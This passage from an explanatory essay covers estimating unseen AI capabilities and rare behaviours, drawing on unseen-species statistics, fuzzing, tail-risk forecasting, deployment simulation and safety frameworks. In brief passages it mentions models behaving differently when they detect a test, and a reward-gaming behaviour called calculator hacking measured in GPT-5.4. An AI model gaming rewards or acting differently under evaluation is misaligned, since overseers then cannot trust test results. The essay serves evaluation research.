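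Evaluators could also have given credit for partial progress. Without it, a model that finds the right weakness but can't finish the program scores zero, the same as a model with no idea where to start. Evaluators can tell the two apart by reading the transcripts, and the first model may need only more time or slightly better programming to succeed.

Testing models on recent discoveries can show whether they are working something out or remembering it. Fluri and colleagues tested six models on an attack published in May 2026, after the training data of all six had ended. Four found a working attack under at least one test condition, and none of the four used the main method from the May paper. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was publicly available in April, so the warning signs were present in an ordinary commercial model before Anthropic announced the attack on HAWK.

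Testing models on all nine of NIST's third-round candidates would cost about $900,000 if each cost as much as HAWK. A leading developer can afford that, but most outside evaluators can't. Safeguards meant to stop criminals can also keep independent researchers from measuring an ability. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work, and they had access to Mythos 5 only through colleagues at Anthropic.

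None of these measures requires a method for finding unnamed capabilities. A scientist model that generates its own tasks might have produced one about breaking a cipher, but any cryptographer could have suggested it.

### What safety frameworks and the EU code require

The leading developers have published frameworks listing the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks cover cybersecurity, which includes codebreaking. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and planned to limit its strongest abilities in that area to trusted testers at first. But developers may list a category without testing every ability within it. Anthropic's system card, for example, had a chapter on cybersecurity but described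 no test of finding flaws in real ciphers.

The frameworks are weaker on capabilities outside their categories. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk had to be "measurable", among other criteria, which rules out an ability that nobody yet has a concept for. A second list covered areas that needed more research, but someone had to identify those first too. In the framework's first version, from December 2023, OpenAI had committed to looking for "unknown-unknowns". The companies revise their frameworks often, so details of the 2025 versions may have changed.

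Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind considers how a model could cause severe harm, then works out which capabilities the model would need. This can identify a capability before any model has it, but only if someone has thought of the harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds in 2025 for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research, and listed cyber operations as an area to investigate. Both companies can add categories when they learn of a new danger, but they need some other process to discover it.

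The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. For models that may pose systemic risks, it commits signatories to evaluations that include "open-ended testing", partly to identify "unexpected behaviours". This testing is meant to help the company understand a systemic risk it has already identified. It would cover a search for new codebreaking abilities, because cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory has to assess, but it doesn't clearly require a search for abilities unrelated to any identified risk.

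A separate step in the code partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to consider what other systemic risks their model might pose, including risks to fundamental rights. A company could use that step to examine whether its model can identify who wrote an anonymous text, an ability that fits none of the frameworks' main categories. But the company would first have to know or suspect that the model could do this.

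## Estimating how much a search has missed

A developer that searches a model for new abilities has to stop at some point and would like to know how many it missed. Ecologists have the same problem, because nobody can catch every insect in a forest. They estimate how many species they missed from the number they caught only once or twice.

### Corbet's butterflies

The naturalist Steven Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He collected 620 species, of which he caught 118 once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943, *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*). According to *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015), Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years.

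In 1956 the statisticians Good and Toulmin found a remarkably simple way to answer him, which is to add and subtract the counts in turn:

118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … + 3 − 3 = 75

Over the whole series, the added counts total 288 and the subtracted counts total 213. The series stops at species caught 24 times because Corbet did not collect every specimen he saw of the more common species.

To see why this works, take a species that turns up λ times on average in two years. If the catches are independent, the chance of catching none is e^(−λ). The chance of missing the species in the first two years and catching it in the next two is therefore

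e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)) = λe^(−λ) − λ²e^(−λ)/2 + λ³e^(−λ)/6 − …

The terms on the right are the chances of catching a given species exactly once, twice, three times and so on in the first two years. Adding them up over all species gives the expected number of species caught once, minus the expected number caught twice, plus the expected number caught three times, and so on. Corbet's table had an estimate of each of these numbers, so he didn't need to know how many species there were or how common each one was.

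For a second trip t times as long as the first, the sum becomes 118t − 74t² + 44t³ − …. One more year (t = ½) should produce about 45 new species, and the year after that only 30. The formula breaks down for trips longer than the first. At t = 2, the last term alone is about −50 million. Orlitsky and colleagues studied versions that work for longer trips because they give the later terms less weight, but proved that the largest usable t grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

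Fisher himself fitted a curve to the counts, which implies about 94 new species in two years. This is higher than 75 partly because the curve predicts 135 species caught once, while Corbet had 118. The estimate of 75 has a standard error of about 22, so the two estimates are compatible. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes a later use of the idea on Shakespeare's vocabulary, which suggested that he knew at least 35,000 words beyond those in his works.

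### The next trial and the missing kinds

Suppose an evaluator runs 2,000 trials of a model and sees 120 kinds of behaviour, 40 of them once and 20 of them twice. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next trial will show a new kind:

kinds seen once ÷ trials = 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2%

The reasoning is that any of the 2,000 trials could have come last, and the last one would have shown something new only if it was one of the 40 whose kind appeared in no other trial.

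*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee for this estimate that holds however common or rare the kinds are. For 2,000 trials, the error will be below about 11 percentage points with 95% probability, a limit too loose to be much help when the estimate is 2%. The typical error in that example is much smaller, roughly 0.4 points. For a million trials, the guaranteed limit is half a point.

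The ecologist and statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound for the number of kinds still missing:

(kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice) = 40² ÷ (2 × 20) = 40

Judging from these trials, the model therefore has at least 160 kinds of behaviour. If all kinds were equally common, the formula would give the expected number missing. When some are much rarer than others, the number missing is higher than the formula gives, because the rarest kinds hardly affect either count. The missing 2% might consist of 40 kinds that each turn up once in 2,000 trials, or mostly of thousands of kinds that each turn up once in 200,000.

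*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives a constructed example in which the bound is far too low. A language model answers a question about oil producers 15 times and gives six different answers, three of them once and two of them twice. Good-Turing puts the chance of a new answer at 20%, close to the true value of 21%. Chao's formula gives a lower bound of 2.25 missing answers, but there are 21. Estimates from such a small sample can also change a lot when a single response changes. If the model had repeated one of the answers it gave only once, instead of repeating its most common answer one more time, the estimates would have fallen to 13% and 0.67.

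### Paths through a program

Security researchers test software by fuzzing, or feeding a program enormous numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any crash it. They have had little basis for deciding when to stop. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed treating each input as a captured animal and each path through the program's code as a species.

Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on a library that many browsers use to read images.

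| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

No input crashed the library. A crash would have counted as a new path, so the chance that the next input reveals a new crash is at most the chance that it reveals a new path. A researcher who has found no crashes can still report this upper limit.

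The estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. Chao's formula gave about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392, and the formula then put the total at 5,408. The 24-hour estimate was slightly too low, as expected from a lower bound, but the 12-hour estimate was much too high, probably because AFL concentrates on variations of inputs that have already reached new paths, so its trials are not independent.

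The same tendency makes sudden discoveries hard to predict. After ten minutes, AFL had run 70.5% of the library's statements, and Böhme's formula predicted it would reach 71.7% in another five minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts were within one percentage point of the true figure. In tests on six programs, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

### Theorems a model can name

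In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used these ideas to estimate how much language models know. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and kept the answers that matched a page on Wikipedia or one of two mathematical sites. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear with 100 times as many requests.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
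|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o named more rare ones and so received the higher estimate. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the method corrects a misleading count.

The last row puts a small Llama model's total at six times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the small model probably does not know six times as many theorems. Claude more likely kept repeating the same famous ones, and the method can estimate only what the same prompt would eventually bring out. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and longer lists raised the totals, which supports this explanation. The figures therefore apply to one way of prompting a model, and a different prompt might reveal many more theorems.

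Another weakness is how far the method extrapolates. To check it, the team hid some of the answers and predicted how many new theorems they contained. The predictions were very accurate, but they covered at most three times as many answers as they were based on. The totals in the table assume 100 times as many. With only 600,000 answers to start from, the guarantees that Orlitsky and colleagues proved are of no use at that distance.

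### What a clean result supports

An evaluator often looks for one particular behaviour and never sees it. If the behaviour has a chance p of appearing in each trial, the chance that it appears in none of n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 such trials, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that would allow up to about 300 occurrences a day.

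Lowering the limit to one a day would take 3 million clean trials. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a harmful output with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about once a day at a million outputs a day. A test of 10,000 trials would have a 1% chance of catching it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities as low as one in a billion, which nobody can measure by simply running the model.

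The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every occurrence of the behaviour. If a monitor detects a fraction s of occurrences, the limit becomes 3/(ns). If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 600 a day.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

Evaluators can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the model came to the behaviour. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74%, so most of the requests that had looked safe had a small chance of producing a harmful answer.

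In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the small chance that a query produces a behaviour to predict what will happen over many more queries. They estimate this probability, p, for each test query, take the ten highest values, and convert each to a score, −log(−log p). Statistical theory suggests that the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the team extends the line to larger numbers.

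Suppose that 1 query in 100 has at least a 0.01% probability of producing the behaviour, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% probability. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −9.2 and −6.9, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm by three quarters. If this trend continues, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a logarithm of about −5.2, which is a probability of 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 should reach 2%. An evaluator could make this forecast from 1,000 queries without having seen the behaviour once.

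The team tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. A tenfold error is large in most fields, but evaluators often have no other estimate. Forecasts that are too low are worse for safety than ones that are too high. Across all the sample sizes the team tried, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

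*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. If a tenth of prompts make a model's answer unusually long, a tenth of those make it far longer, and a tenth of those make it almost endless, then the probability of an almost endless answer is 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the program looks for new prompts near the ones that passed the previous stage, so it needs far fewer trials than direct sampling.

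Both methods need a way to score how close an answer is to the behaviour. Jones and colleagues checked for particular phrases, and Eshra and colleagues measured length and repetition. An evaluator can therefore use either method for a known danger that hasn't yet appeared, but not for an ability that nobody has described.

### Trials that resemble real use

All these estimates assume that the trials come from the same distribution as the uses the evaluator cares about. Böhme's results cover only inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files, and an attacker may have others. Eshra and colleagues build prompts out of word fragments chosen by a formula, and warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often something will happen in practice. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour. A model may also act differently when it detects a test,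 which breaks the assumption even if the prompts are realistic.

The most direct remedy is to take the trials from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this for ChatGPT, with the same replay method it used for programming work. They argue that the remaining problems are running enough conversations and spotting misbehaviour in them reliably. They aimed to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in at least 0.003% of conversations. By the 3/n rule, a clean result at that level requires about 100,000 conversations, assuming the audit misses nothing.

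Their predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later measured. The worst prediction was for a way of gaming rewards that they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as in how software tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

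Even a sample of real conversations covers only some uses. The team left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests made through the API. If the first requests to identify who wrote an anonymous complaint come from one of those sources, replaying the sampled chats will not reveal that the model can do it, however many are replayed.

### Kinds that observers can tell apart

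The estimates also depend on how observers divide what they see into kinds. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) considers what happens to the mathematics when someone splits every species into two, each half as common. In the invented search, a few such decisions change the answer completely:

| How the evaluator counts | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance of a new kind | Missing kinds, at least |
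|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges 20 kinds seen once into 10 pairs | 20 | 30 | 1% | 7 |
| As before | 40 | 20 | 2% | 40 |
| Splits 10 kinds seen twice into 20 | 60 | 10 | 3% | 180 |

The model and the 2,000 trials are the same in every row. Evaluators have no standard for deciding whether two abilities are the same. Butterfly collectors can use biology to settle what a species is, and Li and colleagues could treat two names as one theorem if they led to the same web page. But in the archive of tasks that GPT-4o invented to test itself, an evaluator could count 1,330 tasks or 25 groups. Li and colleagues doubt that their method could yet count proof techniques, because a program can't easily tell which techniques a proof uses.

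An ability that nobody can recognise is a worse problem than uncertain counting. The formulas use rarely seen kinds to estimate what is missing, on the assumption that missing kinds have not occurred yet. But an unrecognised ability may have occurred constantly. A naturalist in 1800 could have watched a million bats fly in the dark and sorted their behaviour into hunting, turning, landing and so on. Every kind would have appeared thousands of times. With no kind seen only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new one would have been zero, although the bats were echolocating on every flight.

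The rule for clean results fails in the same way. If observers can't recognise the behaviour, s is zero, and 3/(ns) gives no upper limit, however large n is. More trials help observers find rare abilities, but to find a common ability they have no concept for, they need to examine the existing trials differently.

Evaluators can measure s for things they know about by planting examples and seeing how many a search recovers. *HoF-Bench* (2026) does this with 95 real software flaws that AI systems had found earlier. Four runs by the best single model recovered 65, while one run by each of four leading models would recover about 68. Forty runs across ten models recovered 84 in total. Different models therefore find some flaws that repeated runs of one model miss, and an estimate based only on those repeated runs would leave them out. But a test like this can include only flaws that someone has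 already recognised, so it can't measure s for the rest.
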